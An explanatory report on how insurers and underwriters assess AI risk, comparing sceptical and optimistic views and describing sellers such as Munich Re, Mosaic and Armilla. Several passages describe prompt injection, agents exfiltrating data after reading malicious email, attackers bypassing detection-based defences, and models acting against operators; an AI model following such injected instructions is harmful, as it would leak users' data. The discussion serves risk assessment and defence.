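# The expertise gap between insurers and frontier AI developers

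## What an underwriter needs to know about an AI system

The expertise gap in AI insurance is the difference between what developers know about an AI system's risks and what an insurer can find out and understand. An underwriter, the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price, faces this gap whenever a customer's business depends on AI, often without anyone having raised the subject. When an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, as Air Canada's did in 2022, or a law firm files a brief with made-up citations, the loss can fall on an ordinary liability policy that never mentions AI. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the broker Aon that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. The paper uses "AI agent" to mean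 a system that takes instructions in plain language, makes a plan and carries it out (placing orders, moving money, changing software) with little or no human oversight.

### How a policy comes about

Commercial insurance usually starts with a broker, who acts for the customer. HMRC's *Introduction to Lloyd's*, part of the British tax authority's internal manual, describes the process at Lloyd's of London, a market where many specialist insurers work under one roof. The customer gives the broker the details of the risk. The broker takes them to an underwriter, who does not deal with the customer directly, and the two discuss premium, terms and conditions. If both remain interested, the underwriter offers to take a percentage of the risk, and other underwriters may take further portions. Once the customer agrees, each underwriter signs a "slip" recording the details.

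Much of what an underwriter knows when pricing a policy comes from a questionnaire. The policy typically runs for a year, and at renewal the underwriter can ask again, change the price or decline to renew. This process is weaker for an AI system because an engineer's description of it may pass through a risk manager and a broker before it reaches the underwriter.

A carrier, the insurance company that bears the loss, can delegate underwriting to a specialist firm called a managing general agent (MGA). *Managing General Agents*, from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists marketing, underwriting, issuing policies and paying claims among the tasks an MGA may take on. The carrier keeps control through the contract. Under the model law that NAIC (2002) published for the states, the contract must set the basis of the rates, the types of risk, the maximum limits and the exclusions,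 among other things. Such delegation is routine. At Lloyd's, where these agents are called coverholders, there were 3,464 at the end of 2022, compared with 77 syndicates bearing risk, according to Lloyd's *How the market works*. A carrier with no AI specialists can therefore sell AI cover through an MGA that has them, though it then has to judge the MGA.

Reinsurers insure the carriers themselves. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2021) gives the example of an insurer whose guidelines cap its net exposure to any single risk at $100 million, and which buys reinsurance so that it can accept larger risks. The customer may never learn of the reinsurance, because the original insurer still owes the claim, as *Reinsurance* (2025) from ACLI, the American life insurers' association, explains. A reinsurer is further from the AI system than the carrier is, but it sees the policies of many carriers, which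 matters for losses that affect them together.

### What loss history does

An underwriter can price private car insurance from past claims without needing to know how a brake works. The claims show how often drivers of a given age and district crash, and what the crashes cost. Suppose 10,000 similar drivers each have a 1% chance a year of a $10,000 claim. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, and if the accidents are independent, the count will fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. The insurer can charge each driver $100 plus expenses and a margin. House insurance works much the same way for kitchen fires and burst pipes.

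An insurer that has covered 300 companies' AI agents for a year without a claim still knows little about the true claim rate, because at the usual 95% confidence level that record is compatible with any rate up to about 1% a year. If a typical claim costs $5 million, the premium before expenses should be $50,000 at a true rate of 1%, but only $5,000 at 0.1%. The agents also change while the insurer waits for more data. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

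The underwriter has to reason from causes: what the system can do, what would stop it from doing harm, and who would get hurt. Some underwriters already work this way. Trout and colleagues point out that property insurers in fire-prone areas look at slope, prevailing wind, brush density and building materials. But those underwriters also have decades of fire loss data from which to estimate how much each factor matters.

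Insurers can sell coverage without historical data, but the price may then reflect little information about the risk. *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the abstract of a study by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues on how insurers priced cyber risk. Many policies used a very simple flat rate. Others factored in revenue and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones used the customer's answers about its security controls.

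An underwriter may not need to fully understand what causes an AI system's behaviour. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, quotes Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, who argues that insurers can evaluate AI applications by the benefit of their predictions without understanding their inner workings. This seems right, since an underwriter needs to know how a system behaves but can leave the model's mathematics to others. However, somebody still has to design the trial and interpret the results, and Jia and colleagues judge that the skills and tools for doing so are lacking.

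### How often, how much, and how many at once

An underwriter needs to know how often a system will cause claims (frequency), how much each claim will cost (severity), and whether many policyholders will claim at once (accumulation). Estimating each takes different expertise, so skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at another.

How often claims arise depends on the AI system and its setting. Trout and colleagues show how far the probability of a claim can diverge by comparing two agents built on the same model with the same safeguards, one that executes trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Industry averages are little help in pricing such different risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer and the lead author's employer, estimated that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage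 grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80% over the period. This fall is encouraging, but the company's analysts consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Its index also combines very different kinds of failure, so an underwriter could not use it to set the brokerage's premium.

Estimating severity requires the least knowledge of AI, at least for ordinary claims. If a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text, the legal exposure resembles that of an employee who does the same, and a claims lawyer can estimate it. The worst losses are harder to estimate, because the most harm an agent could do with the permissions it has is a technical question. The sums at stake also seem to be rising. Trout and colleagues contrast Air Canada's refund with a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which alleges that fabricated claims in Google's AI search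 cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They think each of the pending wrongful death suits could settle for millions or tens of millions.

Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim, suppose every claim comes from one shared defect that affects either all the policyholders or none. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Selling more policies increases the loss in that year.

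Real cases fall between these extremes. If each policy's loss has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it varies) and any two losses have correlation ρ, the standard formula for the variance of the average loss over *n* policies is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). As the insurer adds customers, the part that depends on *n* shrinks towards zero, but the rest stays at σ²ρ. Arnold, a consultant, makes the same point in the opinion piece *Insurers are using AI*, writing that premiums from the many can cover claims from the few only while the losses are sufficiently independent.

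AI strains that condition because many products depend on a few models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the business market for access to such models, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, regard this concentration as the clearest new insurability problem that AI brings. They cite Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who thinks carriers could absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price a provider's mistake that spreads to many customers. Two products built on the same model can still fail very differently if their safeguards differ, so ρ should be less than one, but nobody can yet estimate from claims how much less.

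Jia and colleagues rated nine classical criteria of insurability and judged three to be violated under traditional insurance models: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the imbalance of information between customer and insurer. They were less concerned about loss frequency because they expect enough losses in the medium term to estimate it. They call their ratings subjective, but the pattern is plausible, since claims will accumulate over time, while waiting alone will not show an insurer whether a customer's safeguards work.

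### Deployers and developers

The deployer uses an AI model in a product or business; the developer trains the model. They make very different customers.

Much of what an underwriter needs to know about a deployer concerns its business: what the agent does, who relies on it, what it can access or change, and how well the safeguards work in that setting. The severity of losses depends largely on the deployer's trade, as it does with human staff. To track accumulation, the underwriter needs a record of which model each policyholder uses, but doesn't need an engineer to compile it. There are also enough deployers to form a risk pool. A company such as Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, falls between a deployer and a developer because it builds its product on models that other companies trained. To an insurer it looks more like a deployer, since it probably cannot inspect the underlying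 model much better than the insurer can.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and so few companies develop them that an insurer cannot average losses across thousands of developers. A good liability underwriter can still assess the ordinary lawsuits these companies face over copyright or defamation. To assess extreme losses, the underwriter would have to know what the model could help a malicious user do, how easily that user could defeat the safeguards, and whether the model might act against its operator's intentions. Most of the people who can answer these questions work for the developer. A single failure could also affect every business that uses the model, so losses can accumulate within one policy. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that.

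### Questions for the customer

Trout and colleagues list what an underwriter should ask about an agent beyond the familiar matters of revenue, sector and customers. They do not rank the questions by difficulty. A fair test is whether an experienced underwriter of, say, professional liability could tell a good answer from a bad one without technical help, and by that test the list divides roughly like this:

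| What to ask | Could a generalist judge the answer? |
|---|---|
| Does the agent face customers or work internally? | Yes |
| Does it recommend actions or execute them, and how much do people oversee it? | Yes, given evidence of the oversight |
| How open-ended is its use, how complex is the step from input to output, and does it handle text, code, images, voice or tools? | The description, yes; the effect on failure rates, no |
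| Does it work alone or with other agents? | The fact, yes; how errors would spread, no |
| Who manages AI risk, with what powers and what track record? | Yes |
| How well do those people understand AI? | Only roughly |
| Can the customer track changes to the system and reverse them? | Partly; a cyber underwriter could |
| What filters, rate limits, fallbacks, access controls and monitoring tools are in place? | Their existence, yes; their strength, no |
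| Where did the training data come from, and is its handling secure? | The legal side, yes; the technical side, no |
| What do the tests from before deployment show? | No |
| What do the incident logs, near-miss reports and response plans show? | Mostly |
| When does a person take over, and how often do staff override the agent? | Mostly |
| What warnings and disclosures do users see? | Yes |

A generalist underwriter can cover more of this list than one might expect. Trout and colleagues count questions about the customer's staff among the most valuable, and underwriters already ask similar ones. The safeguards, which directly affect how often losses occur, are harder for a generalist to assess.

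Trout and colleagues suggest that a competent risk manager should be able to explain the "rule of two", which permits an agent at most two of three powers: to process untrusted input, to access non-public data, and to communicate externally or make material internal changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, fetch confidential files and send them out. A generalist could learn the rule in minutes and spot a customer whose documentation shows a breach, but checking that the software's real permissions match the documentation takes an engineer.

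That check matters because, as Trout and colleagues note, customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation. Insurers also have little outside evidence. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the report by Jia and colleagues that insurers can often assess cyber risk from public data, whereas AI mostly sits inside the company that uses it.

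An insurer that cannot tell good answers from bad ones faces adverse selection. Suppose two firms run voice agents that give financial advice, and only one has sound filters and human checks. If both pay the same premium, the careful firm overpays and may leave, while the careless one gets underpriced cover. The insurer's loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) then worsens. Such differences exist. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar capability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed.

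There is less evidence that bad risks are already seeking cover. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions and found more demand among firms that used generative AI heavily or had suffered severe failures. They read this as a hint of adverse selection, which may partly explain it, but heavy users also have more to insure, and an insurer that can measure usage can charge more for heavier use.

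### Signs of the gap

Trout and colleagues illustrate the gap with two surveys. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, gathered 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters. Of the respondents, 45% said their customers' management of AI risk was adequate in most cases. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a disconnect that "should raise red flags".

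The comparison is loose. The Lloyd's respondents were judging AI defined broadly enough to include self-driving cars, while Deloitte's figure concerns only agents. "Adequate" is a weaker standard than "mature", and only 23% of Deloitte's companies made even moderate use of agents, so many of the rest may have had little to govern. The two groups of companies also may not overlap. Lloyd's underwriters may have picked better-run customers, a possibility Trout and colleagues raise, though they doubt it explains the whole difference. But "nearly half" understates the underwriters' confidence. A further 37% thought their customers' procedures adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% thought them inadequate.

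The Lloyd's survey is better evidence taken alone. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because, the association says, insurers are "remote" from their customers' use of AI, collect little data on it during underwriting, and have few claims to learn from. The answers were mostly opinion. On the scenario in which AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice, a third of respondents did not know whether the firms tested their systems adequately, yet only 11% called the risk management inadequate. Some seem to have approved of safeguards they knew nothing about. The percentages deserve little weight because fewer than twenty people answered on any one scenario, but the association's admission that insurers are remote from their customers' use of AI does not depend on them.

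Other evidence also suggests that underwriters are still learning about AI. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *Understanding artificial intelligence risk in insurance products* (2025), the association's head of technical underwriting described it as "at the start of the journey". Urosevic reports in *Quantifying AI risks* that a broker, James Bullock-Webster of New Dawn Risk, brought in a developer who had built and sold a large language model to give Lloyd's underwriters a two-hour seminar. Bullock-Webster wants brokers to act as interpreters between insurers and AI developers. Brokers have a commercial interest in that role, but underwriters who already understood AI would have less need for interpreters.

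People who accept that the gap exists disagree about its consequences. Some think insurers outside the AI companies cannot judge frontier models well enough to price their most serious risks. Some think insurers can build the knowledge, hire it or buy it from specialists. Others argue that insurance can work even if the gap remains, provided that exclusions, payout limits and the structure of the cover keep losses from insurers' lack of knowledge manageable.

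## The view that outside insurers cannot judge frontier AI

Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, make the fullest case for the sceptical view in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They were responding to supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused. The governor vetoed it in 2024, but its supporters still held that liability was the best way to make those companies careful. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that companies would buy insurance to cover the new liability, so the effect of liability on safety would depend on what insurers demanded in return. If a developer that tests its models thoroughly pays the same premium as one that doesn't, the premium gives neither a reason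 to test more.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) predicts that insurers will set premiums for AI coverage by crude measures, such as a company's size and industry, and says this may be enough to keep insurers solvent. But it expresses doubt that insurers can price the difference in risk between two companies of the same size in the same industry.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that AI risk is new and keeps changing. The law does not require companies to report most AI incidents, so the public record consists largely of failures that companies could not hide. AI's part in an incident may also go unnoticed, as when the victim of a cyberattack never learns that the attacker used a model to write the malware. The records also go out of date, because attackers change tactics and companies put new systems to new uses. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception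 for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and may become frequent enough for insurers to model. They make another for narrow guarantees that an AI product will perform to a set standard, which a few insurers have sold for years. Their premise applies mainly to chatbots, agents and the misuse of powerful models.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Cristian Trout (2026) calls the complaint about missing loss data "distracting and misleading", because every new risk lacks such data and stress-testing a live AI system is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. But Trout accepts that the speed of change is a real difficulty. Trout and colleagues also accept this in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, where they expect pricing models built on past claims to lag behind the technology.

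A second premise is that the people with the necessary knowledge work for the developers. Schwarcz and Wolff make a modest version of this claim, writing that an audit of an AI system needs technical experts whom most insurers are unlikely to employ. Trout (2025) makes a stronger one despite opposing the wider view. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance could make frontier AI safer if the law required the right kind of cover, but concedes that "virtually all relevant expertise is concentrated in industry" and that neither insurers nor public agencies have much of it. Trout offers no count of where the experts work, so this is an informed judgement. Trout now works for an AI insurer, but finished the research before joining and received no money from the company for it. The company needs customers to believe that somebody can price AI risk, but it also gains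 if they believe that ordinary insurers can't.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to build expertise slowly, because AI losses fall under many kinds of policy and no single team sees them all. They add that even companies working with AI are unsure how to secure it. They cite a 2025 Accenture survey in which only 20% of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models, and an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those breached, 97% lacked access controls on their AI systems. This last figure may be some evidence against their view, since access controls are an ordinary safeguard that insurers could use to set prices if companies that have them suffer few breaches. But that can't be determined without knowing what share of unbreached companies also lacked controls.

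The third premise is that insurers cannot verify what applicants tell them. A company may truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity) but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. An insurer also cannot check AI from outside the way it can check a computer network, which firms such as BitSight score on open ports, malware infections and other signs visible from the internet. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber MGA, points out in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that an insurer may learn something from a public chatbot about its resistance to malicious instructions, but nothing about an agent's authority or the consequences of its wrong decisions.

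An insurer could ask to look inside the company, but both sides have reasons to avoid this. Customers fear that the insurer will use their data against them in a dispute over a claim. Proeve writes that the insurer may be liable if it finds a weakness and fails to act on it, so it can seem "better not to know". Insurers may not learn much from claims either. Schwarcz and Wolff write that cyber insurers often don't know which safeguards a company had in place when an incident occurred, because the lawyers overseeing the investigation sometimes want to keep that information out of the record in case of a lawsuit.

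The last premise is that competition discourages thorough assessment. Brokers and customers press for a light assessment, and an insurer that insists on an intrusive one may lose business. The cost of the assessment also matters. Suppose two companies give identical answers on a questionnaire, but the more careful one has expected claims of $20,000 a year and the other $80,000. Leaving expenses aside, an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each $50,000. A rival that spends $15,000 examining the careful company can offer it cover for $35,000 and win its business. If the examination costs $40,000, the rival has to charge $60,000 and loses the customer. So an assessment can pay for itself only if it costs less than the careful company would otherwise overpay, which here is $30,000.

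Even the cheaper examination may not stay profitable for long. Other insurers can take the low quote as evidence that the company is safe and offer it cover for $25,000 the next year without examining anything. Trout describes a related problem, drawing on earlier work by Schwarcz and another insurance law scholar, Kenneth Abraham. When an insurer pays to make its customers safer, competitors can lure those customers away with lower premiums and gain much of the benefit.

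### Why the premises lead to a crude price

An insurer can tell two similar companies apart by their claims records or by examining them. If the risk is new and changing, the records are of little use. If insurers lack experts and cannot verify companies' answers, they will examine companies badly, and competition discourages them from spending more to do it well. They then set premiums by what they can easily check, mainly revenue and industry. A company that doubles its spending on safety sees little change in its premium, and Schwarcz and Wolff think it will conclude that the spending mostly benefits its insurer. They say cyber insurers ended up setting premiums this way.

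Insurance Thought Leadership reports that technology companies can already buy AI cover without any assessment of how the AI behaves. Insurers add an AI clause to standard errors and omissions cover, which pays for losses caused by faulty products or services, and base premiums on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. A few specialist insurers do test AI systems before covering them, but Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

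Trout objects that price is only one of an insurer's tools. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks a given safeguard, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, without having to calculate a discount for it. This is a fair objection to the inference that insurance will have no effect on safety if its prices are crude. However, the insurer still has to know whether the applicant has the safeguards and which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on which ones work beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

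### Charging for risk and charging for uncertainty

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a report by its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock. Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model to selected partners prompted the report. Pocock told the trade magazine Global Reinsurance that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Pocock warned that insurers could end up "loading for uncertainty", which means adding a charge to the premium because they don't know how large the risk is.

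Pricing a risk works differently. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 companies whose agents all run on one model, and each claim costs $5 million. If tests have established that each company has a 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer expects 20 claims and charges each company $50,000 before expenses. If the claims are independent, the annual total will fall between about 11 and 29 in 19 years out of 20. The insurer adds a margin for bad years, but needs less margin per policy as it sells more policies.

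Now suppose nobody outside the developer can test the model, and the insurer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, so the expected loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer will face either about 2 claims a year, costing $10 million, or about 38, costing $190 million. Selling more policies doesn't help, because a mistake about the rate affects every policy at once, much like the shared defect in the earlier example of accumulation. A cautious insurer might charge each company $95,000, the right price for the higher rate, which adds $45,000 for uncertainty to the $50,000 premium for the average rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, each customer has paid $95,000 to cover a risk worth $5,000, and a reliable test could have saved it the difference.

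Some prices that insurers have mentioned for frontier AI suggest that the charge could be large. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for a frontier developer might cost 6–10% of the policy limit a year, if insurers sold it at all. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05–0.5% of the limit. On a $200 million policy, the catastrophe cover would cost $12–20 million a year, while typical cyber cover would cost $100,000 to $1 million. Part of the gap must reflect greater danger, since the hypothetical policy covers catastrophes that ordinary cyber policies usually limit or exclude. Nobody can say how large that part is, which is Pocock's complaint.

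Taken literally, Pocock's claim is too strong. An insurer can put a price on a model it has never tested, and $95,000 is such a price, though it reveals little about the model. Independent evaluation would not be enough to price every policy, because two companies can use the same model in very different ways. But Pocock draws out a consequence that Schwarcz and Wolff do not, which is that insurers without good evaluations may treat a provider's scale and brand as signs of safety. That would favour the largest providers and push more customers onto the same few models, increasing the losses that one defect could cause.

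### What better access would change

Some of these premises describe insurance in general. Every new risk lacks loss data, and rivals can undercut a careful underwriter in any competitive market. With AI, the risk also changes faster, companies show fewer outward signs of how well they protect themselves, and too few experts work outside the companies that the insurer would be judging. The general premises mostly show that insurers will choose not to assess companies closely, while those about AI suggest that they lack the ability to do so.

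Whether competition or a shortage of expertise is the greater obstacle to assessment depends on the customer. Frontier developers are few and would need very large policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention from insurers. An insurer collecting a $12 million premium can afford even a $1 million assessment, so a shortage of expertise would explain skipping it much better than competition would. The reverse is probably true for a small company using an AI agent, because a competent engineer could check the agent's permissions, but the check might cost more than the premium. The sceptics' case that outsiders cannot judge AI is therefore strongest for frontier developers, although most of the evidence Schwarcz and Wolff draw from cyber insurance concerns ordinary businesses.

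Suppose evaluation firms, the outside organisations that test AI models or audit the companies behind them, had full access to developers' models, records and staff. Insurers would no longer have to rely on a developer's own account of its safeguards, so the verification premise would fail for developers. The expertise premise would fail too, provided the evaluation firms could hire enough able people. Assessment would also become cheaper, since one evaluation of a model could serve every insurer whose customers use it. If the developer paid for the evaluation and showed the results to all insurers, no insurer would have to pay for knowledge that its rivals then used.

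*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports this view. It describes the imbalance of information between insurers and customers as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring generative AI, and says the other obstacles would be easier to fix once insurers overcame it. That second claim seems right, but much would still be left to fix. Access to a developer would not show an insurer what permissions a bank has given its own AI agent, so someone would still have to examine the bank. The models would also keep changing after the evaluation. And an insurer might learn that a filter blocks most malicious requests without knowing how many claims that prevents. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of how to use test results to estimate the frequency of losses, their likely cost and their effect across a portfolio.

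Schwarcz and Wolff also raise the danger that one widely used model fails everywhere at once, which better access would not remove. This danger helps explain why insurers limit or exclude some AI losses. But it doesn't support the claim that they can't tell which companies are riskier, since an insurer that could rank its customers perfectly by risk would still have to worry about a defect they shared.

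Other legal scholars are more hopeful about the market. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers will meet the demand as they did for cyber cover, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about the supply of cover. But Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to sell AI policies, and the prediction does little to answer them because insurers can sell many policies while charging careful and careless companies much the same.

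Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could overcome their ignorance. They welcomed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), Wolff writes that better disclosure rules could let insurers price more kinds of AI risk. Incident reports would mainly help by supplying missing loss data. To set different prices for applicants based on their risk, an insurer would still need to know whether each applicant's safeguards worked.

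## The view that insurers can build or buy the knowledge

An insurer can test whether an applicant's safeguards work. Trout and colleagues base the optimists' case on this idea. Instead of waiting years for claims, the insurer can have a tester run an AI agent through thousands of simulated cases before customers use it, and count how often it fails. The insurer also doesn't need to match the research staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, because it is pricing how one product behaves in one business.

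Several companies already sell cover on roughly this basis. Some do their own testing and others buy it in.

### Test results in place of claims

Trout and colleagues start with an ordinary expected-loss calculation, multiplying the cost of a failure by its probability per use and the amount of use. They then adjust for the system's design, the customer's sector and accumulation risk, and add a profit margin. Insurers would normally estimate the cost and probability from past claims. Trout and colleagues instead base much of the cost estimate on similar losses that didn't involve AI, and use red teaming to learn how bad a failure could get, for example by finding the most sensitive data an attacker can extract. They estimate the probability from evaluations that imitate the system's real work.

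Suppose a tester runs a retailer's customer-service agent through 10,000 realistic conversations, and in 12 of them it makes a promise the retailer would have to honour. At 200,000 conversations a year, the insurer should expect 240 such promises. If one in a hundred leads to a $5,000 claim, the expected loss is $12,000 a year. A second retailer has the same traffic but better checks, and its agent makes 3 such promises in the same test. Its expected loss is $3,000 a year.

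The "one in a hundred" figure is a guess, and testing the agent can't establish it. But if the guess is off by a factor of three, both premiums are off by the same factor, so the careless retailer still pays four times as much as the careful one. This is a good answer to Schwarcz and Wolff's main complaint, that insurers charge careful and careless companies the same. The method works only for failures common enough to show up in a test, and only if the test resembles real use.

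Trout and colleagues give benchmarks a smaller role. Benchmarks test every model on the same questions, so they help an underwriter sort applications but provide little information about a particular deployment. For systems in which several agents work together, the paper recommends "chaos testing", in which the tester corrupts one agent's output and checks whether the others catch the error or pass it on.

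Somebody still has to know which safeguards deserve a discount. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read. A defence called CaMeL gives firm guarantees because it separates the instructions the agent follows from the data it reads. Other defences try to recognise malicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them. An underwriter who can't tell the two kinds of defence apart will give both the same discount.

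Trout and colleagues want an industry body to write a scoring schedule that reflects such differences. A generalist could then use the score, much as US property insurers use a score for a town's fire protection without inspecting the fire engines themselves. The schedule is still a proposal, and until one exists each insurer needs its own specialists or someone else's. Trout and colleagues also expect that, even with good standards, underwriters will need expertise to interpret the evidence and notice what is missing.

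The main sellers have divided the work like this:

| Seller | Who examines the AI system | Who sets the terms | Who bears the loss | Highest limit announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Its own specialists, using the customer's performance data | Munich Re | Munich Re | Set for each customer |
| Mosaic | Its cyber underwriters, using Munich Re's method | Mosaic | Mosaic, with Munich Re as reinsurer | 15 million (euros, US or Canadian dollars) |
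| Armilla | Armilla and partner firms | Armilla | Insurers and reinsurers, including Chaucer and Swiss Re | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Outside testers and auditors, against the company's own standard | The company | An established insurer (Beazley, for the first public customer) | $50 million |

### Munich Re's in-house team

The reinsurer Munich Re has the longest record of insuring AI. It issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A typical customer of aiSure, its range of AI cover, sells an AI model and guarantees its performance. If the model falls short, the seller has to compensate its own customers, and Munich Re reimburses the seller. Munich Re's *aiSure* page gives the example of Barker, which values luxury assets that borrowers pledge as collateral. Barker pays the difference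 if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers Barker. Munich Re also insures companies against errors in AI they use themselves. For example, it can cover a carmaker whose inspection system starts to miss faults.

Munich Re's underwriters assess a model in two steps. They first look at how the customer built it. In *Insuring AI*, a talk to actuaries, Prosiegel, one of the underwriters, lists what they check: the business problem, the data, the training, and the arrangements for monitoring and updating. They then study the model's past performance, including how much it varies over time and between groups of cases. Emerj, which covers AI in business, reports that Munich Re's team estimates a probability distribution for the measure in the guarantee and uses it to set the threshold.

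Suppose a model catches 98.8% of fraud in an average year, with normally distributed results and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If the seller guarantees 98%, the model will fall short in about 2% of years. Raising the guarantee to 98.4% increases that to about 16% and makes the same model far more expensive to insure. A less stable model, with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.8 points, would miss even the 98% guarantee in about 16% of years. This is presumably why Munich Re bases the premium on both a model's quality and its stability.

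The calculation fails if the future stops resembling the past, which Prosiegel says can happen in two ways. In "covariate shift", the mix of inputs changes, as when a lender whose past borrowers were mostly salaried begins to lend to the self-employed. In "concept drift", the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, as when a recession makes the same kind of borrower default more often. Munich Re takes on both risks for MKIII, which sells a loan-decision model to credit unions. A recession could also disrupt every insured loan model at once.

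This work is familiar to a reinsurer. Prosiegel compares an AI model to an insurance company's book of policies, with predictions in place of policies and an error rate in place of a loss ratio. In both cases, Munich Re insures against a result worse than expected.

Munich Re's eight years in this market are good evidence that an insurer can build technical knowledge of AI. But most of its named customers sell models that make one kind of prediction many times, and whose errors become apparent when a loan defaults or a fraud succeeds. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses. Schwarcz and Wolff made an exception for this kind of guarantee, so Munich Re's record isn't evidence against their view.

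Munich Re has since extended aiSure to generative AI, where it covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), discrimination and copyright claims. The same method could work for hallucinations if somebody checks enough answers to establish an error rate. Copyright is harder because the loss depends partly on whether an owner notices and sues.

Munich Re also created a separate service, CertAI, to validate AI systems. According to ProgramBusiness, aiSure concerns a model's performance, while CertAI concerns whether a system is trustworthy. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer IAIS, lists the six things CertAI assesses: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, robustness, security, and data protection. Although Munich Re has its own AI team, it bought some of the knowledge for this service by taking a majority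 stake in CertX, a Swiss certification company, in late 2021. Fraunhofer IAIS supplied more as technical partner.

### Mosaic borrows the method

Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, sells a version of the aiSure guarantee to AI vendors. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* explains that Mosaic's existing cyber underwriters write and distribute the policies, while Munich Re supplies the technical method and acts as reinsurer. The cover supplements a vendor's cyber and professional policies, which still pay for outages, data breaches and negligence.

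Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, describes the process in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. The vendor provides historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Mosaic uses the data to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic, then writes a required level of accuracy into the policy. A property valuation tool might have to come within 10% of the sale price, or a quality-control system might have to find 95% of defects. If the model misses its target, the policy pays without anyone having to prove negligence or explain the failure.

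This is the clearest case of an insurer borrowing expertise. Munich Re developed the method, and cyber underwriters at another company can now apply it. Bertram says in the interview that the product has claims experience going back to 2018, but gives no figures. The method requires a record of predictions and outcomes, so it wouldn't help Mosaic with a new agent that answers emails and moves money. That agent has no such record, and nobody has defined what counts as a correct action for it.

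### Armilla goes from testing to underwriting

Armilla, a Canadian firm founded in 2020, began by testing AI systems for companies that built or bought them. An earlier Lloyd's profile describes it as an assurance firm that hoped to become a managing general agent (MGA). The current Lloyd's profile, *Armilla AI*, describes it as both an MGA and a Lloyd's coverholder, and Lloyd's calls it the first dedicated solely to AI liability.

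Armilla now offers up to $25 million of cover per company, according to *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026), which Armilla published. The risks covered include hallucinations, harmful or biased outputs, privacy claims and copyright infringement. The money comes from a group that includes Chaucer, Swiss Re, Axis Capital, Convex and Greenlight Re.

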